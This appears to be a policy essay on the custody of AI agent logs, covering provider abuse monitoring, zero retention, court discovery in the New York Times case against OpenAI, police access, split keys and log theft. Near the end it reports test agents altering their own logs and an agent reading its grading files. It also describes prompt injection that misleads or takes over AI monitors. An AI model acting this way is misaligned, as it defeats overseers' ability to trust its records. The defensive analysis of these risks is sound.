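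In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research says Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the provider to keep the alert. In his view, zero retention moves the forensic work to the customer. He also warns that Private Safety Processing detects misuse but doesn't give the business a full forensic record.

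An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI and Hugging Face both mishandled early warnings in the summer, despite having far more security expertise than most law firms. A small customer that holds its own logs should at least arrange for someone to respond to alerts at weekends, perhaps a specialist company under its own duty of confidentiality.

### When somebody has stolen the customer's key

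Customer custody works better when credentials are stolen, at least if the thief has taken only the key for the AI model. The law firm then stores the thief's prompts and receives the alert. It can tell within minutes that none of its solicitors asked for a list of a hospital's servers, and it can cancel the key. A reviewer at the provider would need longer, and would have to read the firm's genuine conversations to learn what was normal.

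If the thief has broken into the firm's whole cloud account, holding the logs there could make things much worse, because the thief could read a month of clients' files in one place and then delete the alerts. The firm can reduce this risk by using separate credentials for the model and the storage, and by sending alerts to a system outside that account. The provider would be a useful backup if it also received the alerts and had an emergency phone number for the firm.

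A campaign that uses keys stolen from ten different companies is even harder to detect, because each company's logs are in its own storage and may contain only one or two odd sessions. Anthropic designed EFS to detect attacks "across many sessions and accounts", but its announcement doesn't make clear whether that includes different customers' accounts. If EFS can connect activity across customers, it must be moving some information about each customer's traffic out of that customer's storage. If it can't, it will miss some of the attacks that Anthropic used to justify the 30-day rule.

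On balance, a business with a competent security team should hold the text, and the provider should receive an alert that the business can't block, with enough detail to tell an emergency from a nuisance. The choice is closer for a small firm, which gains less from holding the text if nobody opens the alerts, and which might reasonably prefer a provider's trained reviewers for work that isn't privileged. Neither arrangement deals well with a guilty customer who holds the only evidence, though an outside custodian might help in that case.

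### What rests on the companies' word

A customer can check some of the providers' promises. It can confirm that its data arrives in its own storage and that a Safety Case contains no prompts. If the customer manages its own key, its cloud service can normally record each use of that key, which shows when the monitor read the logs.

Once the provider's software has decrypted the text, the customer can't see what happens to it. The customer has to trust that the software doesn't keep a copy, that it outputs only the narrow signal, that nobody at the provider can view the text, and that no one uses it for training. A customer-controlled key doesn't protect the original request either, because the provider needs the readable prompt to run the model. The key protects only the stored copy, and withdrawing it doesn't affect any readable text the provider has already copied.

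The 30-day rule requires the same kind of trust. Only Anthropic can confirm that it deletes the data on time or that its record of staff access is complete, although eligible customers can ask for logs showing when somebody opened their data.

The praise in Anthropic's September announcement doesn't settle these points. Wells Fargo was pleased that its logs would stay "in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys", but it was among the companies that had helped shape the product, and EFS had not yet launched. The endorsements are good evidence that the design meets large customers' requirements, but not that outsiders have tested it.

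Errors are more likely than deliberate deception. There is no particular reason to think that either company is lying, and both would lose a lot of business if a customer caught them keeping secret copies. But a debugging tool might record text it shouldn't, or an update might change what the monitor sends back without anyone noticing. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the challenges such designs face. Secure enclaves could let customers check which program is reading their data, so they would need to rely less on trust.

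### Running the model in-house

A business can avoid the choice by downloading an open model, whose weights the developer has published, and running it on its own computers. The prompts then never go to an AI provider, so there is no abuse-monitoring log, no list of exceptions and no promise to verify. Hugging Face did this when it investigated the attack on its systems.

For the law firm, this would remove the same two copies as ZDR, and nobody could reverse it by sending a letter. It wouldn't affect what the agent sends to the legal database or the compensation company.

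A firm that runs its own model would also have to do all of its own monitoring. A provider sees attacks on thousands of customers and can train its filters to recognise them, whereas the firm would see only attacks on itself. It would need to buy or rent suitable hardware, keep the software secure, and employ someone who understands it. Renting the hardware from a cloud company would again mean trusting an outsider with the machine on which the text is readable. The firm would also give up models such as Fable, which Anthropic doesn't offer for download.

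Some products with "self-hosted" in their name don't go this far. Anthropic lets customers host Claude Managed Agents themselves, so the customer stores the session transcripts and can have the original form of ZDR. But the model still runs on a provider's servers, so every prompt goes there. The original form of ZDR excludes Fable and Mythos unless Anthropic makes an exception.

An open model keeps a customer's secrets from any provider, but it also leaves no provider able to notice a crime. For the public, this is the opposite weakness to that of the 30-day rule. Someone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. These risks are a reason for providers to offer customer custody. If the only hosted option requires a law firm to let strangers read its clients' files, the firm may move to an open model, where nobody outside the firm would detect stolen credentials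 or misbehaving agents.

A firm could use two models. It could run a modest open model in-house to read the passenger's report, remove her name and anything else that identifies her, and pass on only the injuries and the dates that matter. A more capable hosted model could then draft the letter. The in-house model would sometimes miss a detail, so the firm would need to test it on old files first. But whatever it removed would not appear in the provider's log, the firm's own EFS storage or any query the hosted model later wrote for another company's database.

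## Who else can demand or hold the logs?

A court can order Anthropic or OpenAI to hand over a business's prompts, even if the company has promised that its own staff won't read them. Both companies' policies make an exception for legal demands, and a policy without one wouldn't bind a judge. The order goes to whoever stores the log. If the Dublin law firm stores its agents' conversations, an opponent in a lawsuit has to demand them from the firm, which can object on its client's behalf. If the provider stores them, the firm has to rely on the provider to object.

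A court can't obtain records that were never kept. In 2025, a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would normally delete. The order didn't affect businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) because OpenAI had never stored their prompts, as its chief operating officer explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025).

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

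That order came from a copyright case. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles to train AI models. It also alleges that ChatGPT reproduces articles for its users, sometimes word for word. The best evidence on that point is what ChatGPT has written to people, so the Times and several other news publishers with similar claims asked for users' conversations.

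In January 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting any chat logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused a blanket order but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would. In *Order* (Wang, 2025), she directed OpenAI to keep everything it would otherwise delete, "whether such data might be deleted at a user's request" or because privacy laws required it.

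OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep them in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. The order covered most ChatGPT accounts and business use of OpenAI's API without ZDR, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities.

OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The exception was a sensible concession to European law, but it came late. By then, a chat that someone in Dublin deleted in May would have been kept for months under a New York court's order.

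By then the two sides were arguing about which conversations the publishers could read. The publishers had proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the 20 million dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and included none from business customers. OpenAI used software to remove names and other identifying details. In October 2025 it proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' articles. The publishers wanted all 20 million, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them.

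OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' articles. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% might be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 conversations out of 20 million. People use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money, and OpenAI argued that these users had a right to privacy even after it removed their names. It relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court faulted a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting it to the relevant ones.

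Some critics thought OpenAI had created the problem itself. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data," the law lecturer Ryan Kriger said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. OpenAI had tens of billions of chats, but the criticism is a little unfair because many users want to find their old chats again.

On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld Wang's decision. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he considered conversations potentially relevant even if they didn't reproduce articles, because they might support OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. He found that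 users were protected enough by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs, and that no rule obliged Wang to choose the least burdensome method. Stein also distinguished *Rajaratnam*, where the recordings were secret and possibly illegal. ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, and nobody disputed that it had stored them lawfully.

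The argument about voluntary disclosure is much weaker for agents. The passenger in the law firm's case gave nothing to any AI company. She is more like someone who happened to be on the line when police tapped a phone. The 20 million conversations must also mention many people like her, because users ask ChatGPT about their relatives, patients and colleagues.

Removing identities also proved difficult. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the conversations with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and in January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop copyrighted books and articles from being reproduced, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

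In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege in their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace more than a million of those chosen for the sample. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it couldn't readily search its logs when it already had a searchable, de-identified set of 78 million conversations. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026).

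In September both sides asked for judgment without a trial. *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found only 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on that sample. They have also held back some of their claims against OpenAI until the court rules on the penalties, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main questions on 2 November.

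OpenAI's plan to search first would have exposed far fewer people. But a company accused of hiding evidence shouldn't decide which evidence its opponents see. A neutral, court-appointed expert could have run the publishers' searches on the full sample and passed on only the matches, plus a random selection to check what the searches had missed. That would have largely addressed both objections.

### What an order can't reach

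American courts can make a party produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI disclaimed all three for ChatGPT Enterprise logs. Leaving the logs with the customer can therefore redirect a demand from the provider to the customer, as well as keep the provider's staff from reading them. But the customer may then have more to hand over. If the Dublin firm kept every message for a year in case of a leak, an opponent in a lawsuit could ask for all of them. When the logs at issue came from its own staff's use of an OpenAI-based tool, even the Times claimed the privilege that protects reporters.

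ZDR is the stronger protection, although its exceptions leave some text that a court can demand. It also protects only past communications, because a court could try to make a provider start saving prompts. In 2007 a Californian magistrate judge gave a similar order to TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search engine that had argued it kept no logs. TorrentSpy had to start saving visitor data that it had previously held only briefly in its servers' memory. Some governments can also order live interception.

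### Warrants for prompts

Police can demand logs too. In the United States they generally need a warrant to read stored messages, but they can usually get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, which is easier to get than a warrant.

Loeb & Loeb describe a Department of Homeland Security warrant requiring an AI company to identify a user in a child-abuse investigation. According to the law firm, investigators didn't have his prompts and knew only that he had told an undercover agent he used a chatbot. *Forbes* gave a different account when it reported a Homeland Security warrant of this kind in October 2025. It said the suspect had shared two harmless prompts with the agent, one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character, and investigators asked OpenAI who had typed them.

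A search for a sentence that a suspect is known to have written should lead to one person, but a search for everyone who has discussed child abuse would also lead to victims, teachers, novelists and lawyers. Police have already had search engines run broad searches of this kind. After an arson attack in Denver killed five people in 2020, they used a warrant to have Google identify accounts that had searched for the address. Colorado's supreme court allowed the evidence in 2023 because the police had acted in good faith, but it didn't settle whether such warrants are valid.

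A search like this of agent logs could reach people who have never used AI. A search for the passenger's name would bring up the law firm's conversation, which includes her medical report. Loeb & Loeb propose cutting the link between users and their prompts, for example by letting people prove cryptographically that they have paid without revealing who they are. This would help someone who asks a chatbot about her own illness without giving her name, but it would do little for the solicitor, whose prompts name her client, the passenger and probably the firm.

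### When should a provider call the police?

Sometimes the provider has information before the police do. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided not to, because its test for referring a user was a credible and imminent plan, and it saw none. It contacted the police after the attack, and later found that the attacker had opened a second account.

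OpenAI then relaxed its test so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. It said it would have referred the account under the new rules. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold above which every AI company would have to report a user.

The case for a legal duty to report threats is that, without one, a private company decides in secret whether a town hears about a threat, and calling the police may bring the company bad publicity. Banning the attacker's account also didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. But it is much easier to tell which conversation mattered after a shooting than before it. OpenAI has more than a billion users. If one in a million wrote something each week that crossed the threshold, OpenAI would send police around 1,000 names a week, and most of those people would probably be writing fiction, venting or ill. A visit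 from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis, and people who fear such a visit may stop telling anyone, including a chatbot, what they are thinking.

In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that even lawyer-client privilege may give way when there is a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires companies that host users' content to promptly tell the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The act doesn't require them to monitor all users for such crimes. It isn't clear how far the reporting duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

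The imminence requirement seems to be the weakest part of OpenAI's old test. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so there may have been no imminent plan to find in June. A better rule would require companies to report serious and reasonably specific threats to life even when they can't tell how soon someone might act. Trained reviewers should decide what to report, and the report should go to a police unit that can involve health workers instead of automatically sending a patrol car.

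Any such law also needs to account for providers that can't read the text. If the customer holds the conversations and the provider receives only a label such as "violence, high severity", the provider can't tell a threat from a crime novel. A badly drafted duty to report could push it to store everybody's prompts as a precaution. The law should therefore apply to what a company already knows and state that it creates no duty to keep logs.

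### What telephone records taught governments

Parties other than companies and their customers could hold logs. Governments have already tried two arrangements for telephone records, which are metadata, and both are relevant to the custody of logs and access to them.

A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep everybody's communications metadata for between six months and two years, so that the authorities could investigate serious crime. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down. The directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to crime and people whose communications were subject to professional secrecy. It didn't require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand, had no objective criterion for limiting who could use the data, and didn't ensure that the data stayed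 in the EU.

Private companies held the records, and the court still found a serious interference with privacy. So leaving logs with private companies doesn't protect privacy enough if the law makes them store everything and gives officials access to it too easily. In later cases the court accepted some narrower forms of retention, such as targeted retention to fight serious crime. A law that made every provider keep the full text of all agent traffic would be much harder to defend than the 2006 directive, which didn't cover content.

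In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting and holding records of most Americans' phone calls. Under the USA Freedom Act of 2015, the records stayed with the phone companies, which didn't have to keep them any longer than usual. To get them, the NSA had to give a specific term, such as a phone number, and convince a court that there was reasonable suspicion linking it to international terrorism. In an emergency the attorney general could approve a request before going to the court, but had to apply within seven days.

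The government could then ask for the records of a target's contacts and those people's contacts. If everyone has 100 contacts, that is about 10,000 people for each target. In 2017 the NSA received more than 530 million records under orders covering about 40 targets. The next year it announced it was deleting three years of records because phone companies had sent some it had no authority to receive. It later stopped using the programme. Leaving the records with the companies was an improvement because the NSA no longer had everybody's calls to search, but the access rule was still broad and nobody had checked well enough what the companies sent.

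The emergency procedure is worth copying for agent logs. An investigator who needs to stop an attack at night could open the relevant records at once, if an independent person reviews the decision within days and can order the investigator to delete what they took.

### Four ways to bring in an outsider

Outsiders could help when the company holding the logs is itself under suspicion, such as a customer using agents to break into competitors' systems or a provider that prefers not to know what its model did. Ezell and colleagues would leave the logs with the companies, which would give investigators access on request. They recommend that developers and deployers store complete records for an initial period by default, and keep them longer if an investigation begins or the agent does risky work such as making purchases. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero data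 retention (ZDR), and suggest strict rules on who is eligible for it.

That works only if the company answers the request honestly. There are four main ways to depend less on it:

| | Independence | Access in an emergency | Size as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent custodian | Good, if the companies it serves can't dismiss it | Fast, if it has staff on call | Very large, if it serves many companies |
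| Regulator | Independent of companies but not of the government | Has legal powers, but may be slow | Very large |
| Auditor with temporary access | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Slow, unless agreed in advance | Small, if the auditor keeps no copy |
| Key split between parties | Good, if the parties have different interests | Depends on enough of them answering | Smaller, because a thief needs several shares as well as the log |

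An independent custodian would store logs for many companies and release them under published rules. It could keep evidence that a guilty customer would like to delete. President Obama considered a similar body for phone records in 2014, but worried that it would cost more, raise new legal questions and possibly be less accountable. The custodian would also hold the secrets of thousands of businesses in one place. Courts and police could demand logs from it too, and it might have less reason than the law firm to fight for the firm's client.

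A regulator could compel companies to cooperate and could compare incidents across the industry. But a regulator that permanently held agent logs would give the government a searchable record of what businesses and their clients were doing. The FBI's trouble protecting its own surveillance data is a good reason not to build another collection like it. Regulators should have the power to demand particular logs after an incident, but should not store everyone's logs in advance.

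Temporary access lets an outside body inspect logs without building its own collection of them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best recent example, because it produced findings that embarrassed OpenAI without any outside body taking charge of OpenAI's logs. But METR investigated after the attack, too late to prevent it, and OpenAI kept some control over what METR could publish.

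Auditors who work on a company's own machines also depend on the company in smaller ways. In the copyright case, the publishers' experts had to search OpenAI's training data on computers OpenAI provided in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that no data was lost. Whoever is right, auditors need to save their results somewhere the audited company can't alter them. A law or contract should also guarantee them access before anything goes wrong, because a company with something to hide is unlikely to let them in voluntarily.

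The fourth option leaves the encrypted log in one place and divides the key among several parties. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the law firm, its AI provider and an outside lawyer are to hold one share each, and any two of them should be able to open the log. The key is a secret number s. A computer picks a random number a and calculates the shares from a straight line:

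f(x) = s + ax

The firm gets f(1), the provider f(2) and the lawyer f(3). Two points determine a line, so any two parties can calculate s, its value at zero. If s is 7 and a is 5, for example, the shares are 12, 17 and 22, and the firm and the provider can calculate 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. A single point fits a line with any value of s. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

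Under this arrangement, neither the provider nor the outside lawyer could read the client's file alone. If the firm were the suspect, the other two could open the log without its permission. The parties must be independent of each other, however. In 1993 the US government proposed splitting the keys to its Clipper encryption chip between two agencies, but both were part of the executive branch.

For the law firm, a split key combined with a right to temporary access looks best. The firm would keep its encrypted logs for a few weeks, in storage where nobody could delete them early without a second party's approval. The outside lawyer would have someone on call at night and would review any emergency access soon afterwards. An auditor could then examine the relevant conversations on a machine that the lawyer controls, without taking a copy. A court could still order the parties to combine their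 shares of the key, but at least two of them would learn of the order, and one would be a lawyer with a duty to object if it went too far.

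## Do monitoring records become a security risk?

Whoever holds an agent log also has to protect it from theft, because it may contain enough information to help an intruder break into several other systems. Splitting the decryption key helps, but ordinary logs don't have this protection.

### What a thief would find

A web server's ordinary log has one line per request, with the time, the visitor's network address, the page they wanted and whether the server could deliver it. Someone who steals the log learns which pages people visited, but rarely gets any documents.

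An agent's log contains much more, since it can hold the whole message list. Pirch and colleagues point out that the user may see only part of that list, so the list can include sensitive data that nobody meant to show the user. If an agent opens a settings file that contains a password, the password goes into the log.

Security Arsenal, a security company, describes a decoy AI server that strangers found and listed in directories of free models. A developer's coding agent then sent the server a real request containing the conversation so far, a list of files and their folders, and every tool the agent could run on the developer's computer.

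A central log gathers such requests from every agent in an organisation. At the law firm, the email system, the case files and the accounts each have their own passwords and permissions. A clerk who isn't allowed to open a divorce file can't read it in the case system, but might find half of it in the agent log. An intruder could find the passenger's medical report by searching the log for "epilepsy", without knowing which case she was involved in.

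Microsoft sells a gateway feature, Generative AI Insights, that records the full prompt or tool message for each request and response. Customers can stream these records to their security-monitoring systems, which creates another copy. Another Microsoft feature records only which AI services each employee uses and how often, so a thief would learn far less from its records.

Thieves could find secrets in logged prompts without reading much of them. KQL Search, a library of database queries, has a query that searches these logs for cloud access keys, private encryption keys, login tokens, likely card numbers and batches of ten or more email addresses. It helps defenders find secrets that people should not have typed, but an intruder with the same access could run it too.

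### Databases left open

In January 2025, Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Within minutes, its researchers found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password, as Fortune (2025) also reported. One table had more than a million log entries, going back to 6 January, with users' chats and secret keys in plain text. Visitors had full control of the database, so they could presumably have changed or deleted entries as well as copied them. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz contacted the company.

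Outsiders could have taken the exposed data, but Wiz's account doesn't establish whether anyone else found the database first. Wiz limited its own queries to avoid intruding further.

A similar mistake came to light in October 2026 at 302.ai, an aggregator that offers many AI models through one service. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the news site Cybernews found an open storage area with 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs that contained personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the files also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal copied any of it. Chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, but an aggregator's logs are a particular worry because they can include prompts meant for many providers, and a provider that deletes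 its own copy at once has no control over the aggregator's.

Chat applications have also exposed conversations through their sharing features. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results* (2026) reported in July that search engines were listing public links to Claude conversations, some of which contained working keys, cryptocurrency wallet details and CVs. In October researchers found more than 6,800 links to shared conversations with Meta's Muse assistant in public domain-name records, and Meta paused the feature, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026). Users had created the links in both cases, and nobody had broken into a log, but many users probably assumed that only the people they sent the links to would find them.

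### Secrets that attackers used

Theft is harder to prove than exposure because a thief can copy data and leave the original in place. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security firm Dragos addressed this by planting decoy secrets in two million prompts. Many were working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, and no legitimate system had any reason to use them. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so when somebody tried a key, Dragos knew which prompt they had read and where Dragos had sent it.

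KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that attackers used secrets stolen from three companies that host AI models. None knew about the theft until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attacker took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October and got a couple of hundred keys. Attackers tried some keys within hours, then looked for stored files and passwords and tried to create accounts so they could return.

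Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, the attacker didn't steal logs, and storing nothing wouldn't have prevented the theft. In the other two breaches, the thieves took some requests that Dragos had marked for zero data retention (ZDR). Dragos hasn't named the providers, so outsiders can't check whether the thieves also reached stored prompts.

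There is better evidence about storage at a Chinese AI lab, also unnamed. Between July and October, the lab opened secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those that Dragos had marked for ZDR or no data collection. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Whoever posted the link may well have been investigating Dragos's complaint, but Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so they must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

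A company that records how people use a service can also lose that data. In November 2025 an attacker stole a dataset from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its website for developers. It included the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's API customers but no prompts. Someone could use these details to target customers with fake emails from OpenAI, but the theft was much less damaging than if it had included conversations.

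Companies have left large archives of stored prompts open, and attackers have found uses for what prompts contain, though none of these cases is a proven theft of such an archive. The Salt Typhoon attacks, in which hackers reached American carriers' wiretap systems, showed that spies will target monitoring equipment. Waiting for a proven theft before treating prompt archives as targets would be unwise.

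### Why scrubbing isn't enough

An obvious precaution is to remove secrets and personal details before storing anything. Microsoft addressed this in November 2026 in *Announcing protected Gen AI content in Azure Monitor Application Insights*, which concerns a service that companies use to record how their software behaves. Microsoft is working on ways to scrub sensitive content from AI logs, but warns that doing so at scale is costly and "will never be 100% effective".

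Software can find some kinds of sensitive data more easily than others. A cloud access key has a recognisable pattern, so software can find it fairly reliably. The query from KQL Search looks for card numbers as runs of 13 to 16 digits, which also match some order numbers. A diagnosis has no fixed pattern, and a phrase like "the woman in the car that hit the school bus on Tuesday" identifies someone without using her name. A more aggressive filter would catch more of this information but might ruin the log, as happened when OpenAI made 19 billion redactions in the conversations it gave to news publishers.

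Even a very good filter leaves many secrets in a large log, and a thief may need only one. Suppose a company stores 30 million exchanges, and one in a thousand contains a working password. A filter that removes 99% of those 30,000 passwords still leaves 300.

Microsoft concludes that the only sure way to protect the text of a model's inputs and outputs is not to collect it. But developers need that text to test and improve an agent, and it is often their best clue to what went wrong because they can't easily look inside the model. Microsoft's second choice is to collect the text and let only a few people read it.

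### Microsoft's protected table

Application Insights previously stored prompts and responses with a customer's other diagnostic records. Anyone in the customer's organisation with the standard "Reader" role for those records could open them. Microsoft had deliberately made access broad so that staff could find faults quickly. Broad access is reasonable for a record of a slow web page, but much less so for a prompt or response that contains a medical report.

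AI content now goes into a separate table, called AppGenAIContent, which the customer can restrict. Microsoft suggests an arrangement like this:

| Who | Before | After the customer restricts the table |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with ordinary access | All diagnostic records, including prompts, responses and tool calls | Diagnostic records without the AI content |
| A developer investigating an incident | The same | AI content for a limited time, on request |
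| A small security or compliance team | The same | Permanent access to AI content, under close audit |

This is a sensible design, since most debugging doesn't require the text of a prompt. But the customer has to mark the new table as protected and also stop the content from going to the old location. If it does only the first, a copy remains open in the old location. Microsoft planned to automatically stop sending content there in December 2026, but customers can postpone the change for up to a year.

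The move could also break existing security checks. KQL Search's query looks in the old location for leaked keys. After the move, it would return no results until someone rewrote it, and a security team might wrongly conclude that no keys had leaked.

Software can also carry content out of the protected table. Microsoft offers an AI agent that reads logs and explains incidents, so a person may not have to see the raw text. The agent can open only what its user can open, but Microsoft keeps the user's questions and the agent's answers for up to 30 days, even after the user closes the session. If an answer quoted the passenger's diagnosis, that would create a copy outside the table the customer had restricted.

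### The exposure sum

The number of exchanges that a thief could take from a log is easy to estimate:

exchanges per day × share kept × days kept

Suppose a company handles a million exchanges a day. The middle column below shows what a thief could copy in a single visit. The last column assumes that the intruder stays undetected for 90 days and copies everything already in the log plus everything added during that time.

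| What the company keeps | Stored at any one time | Taken over a 90-day stay |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, for a year | 365 million | 455 million |
| Everything, for 30 days | 30 million | 120 million |
| 1% of exchanges, for 30 days | 300,000 | 1.2 million |

Cutting retention from a year to 30 days reduces the number of records an intruder can steal in a single visit by a factor of 12. If the intruder stays for 90 days, the reduction is less than a factor of four, because they can also copy new records as they arrive. Keeping a smaller share of messages reduces the loss by the same factor in both cases.

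The sum makes a 1% sample look safer than it is for agents, because each request to the model repeats much of what came before. Suppose the million exchanges come from 20,000 sessions of 50 exchanges each. If the company keeps a random 1% of exchanges, the chance that it keeps at least one from a given session is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

So the sample would include part of about 39% of sessions, and an exchange from near the end of a session might contain nearly all of it. The company would do better to choose 1% of sessions and keep those whole. It would store the same number of exchanges, but a thief would find only 200 of each day's sessions instead of nearly 8,000.

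A random sample of exchanges is fine for measuring how often agents make mistakes, but it is nearly useless for investigating a particular leak, because the company has probably discarded the relevant exchange. A company that wants to catch leaks will prefer to keep the exchanges its filter flags, and 300,000 of those would be much more valuable to a thief than 300,000 random ones.

### People with permission

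Some people who misuse logs are allowed to open them. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia. He had used his access to look up the email address and phone number behind an account that criticised the Saudi royal family. Encryption wouldn't have stopped him, because the system was designed to show him the data.

Sometimes the person who runs an AI service steals customers' data. Dragos found sellers on an open marketplace who offered AI models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and collected what customers sent. KBY Technologies describes one person in France who took passwords from two prompts and entered them by hand to try to take over a server. Customers who choose an AI service only by price could end up sending their prompts to someone like this.

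Inside an honest company, it helps to give fewer people access, make that access expire, and limit how many messages each person can open. The Dublin firm's reviewer should need to open about 20 flagged messages a day, so the software could stop anyone who tries to open 200 and alert a second person. The firm also needs a record of who opened what, stored where the reviewer can't edit it.

### Agents that change their own logs

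An agent may be able to tamper with the log of its own work by deleting an entry, leaving something out or recording something it didn't do, as some of OpenAI's test agents did. Even an agent that hasn't turned against its owner might do this, because an attacker who hijacks it with hidden instructions has an obvious reason to cover their tracks. A false log can also harm innocent people. If it shows that the solicitor asked for the report to be forwarded, she may lose her job over a request she never typed.

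Pirch and colleagues found that in all four agents they examined, the part of the program that enforces rules about files runs with the same privileges as the part that processes incoming text. This makes tampering easier. If malicious text gets control of the part that processes it, the file rules may not prevent it from altering a transcript stored in an ordinary folder.

Bühler and colleagues tested a recorder that runs outside the agent and doesn't rely on the agent's own account. It caused no significant slowdown, and its rules detected four of five kinds of attack, with no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. The recorder also showed, where ordinary tests had not, that the agent had read the files used to grade it in 7% of the tasks where it passed every test in all three attempts.

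Tamper-evident storage can reveal that someone changed an entry later, but it doesn't detect entries that were false when written. A company therefore also needs the outside recorder.

### Monitors that read hostile text

Unlike a simple search program, an AI model that reads logs may mistake text in them for instructions. The logs contain web pages, emails and tool results, many of them written by strangers, and the model receives this text together with its own instructions. Bühler and colleagues note that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead a model that is judging the agent's behaviour. A web page that misled the agent might also lead the monitor to conclude that nothing was wrong.

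A monitor with too much access could itself cause a leak. If it can read every client's conversations and also send emails, an attacker who takes control of it through text in a log entry may be able to obtain those conversations without breaking into the log. The monitor should therefore be unable to contact outside systems or change records. It should be able to return only a short verdict in a fixed format, which limits how much it can reveal. Fixed rules about which files and hosts an agent may use are a good second check because text on a web page can't override them, but they don't account for what a message means.

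### What a missing log costs

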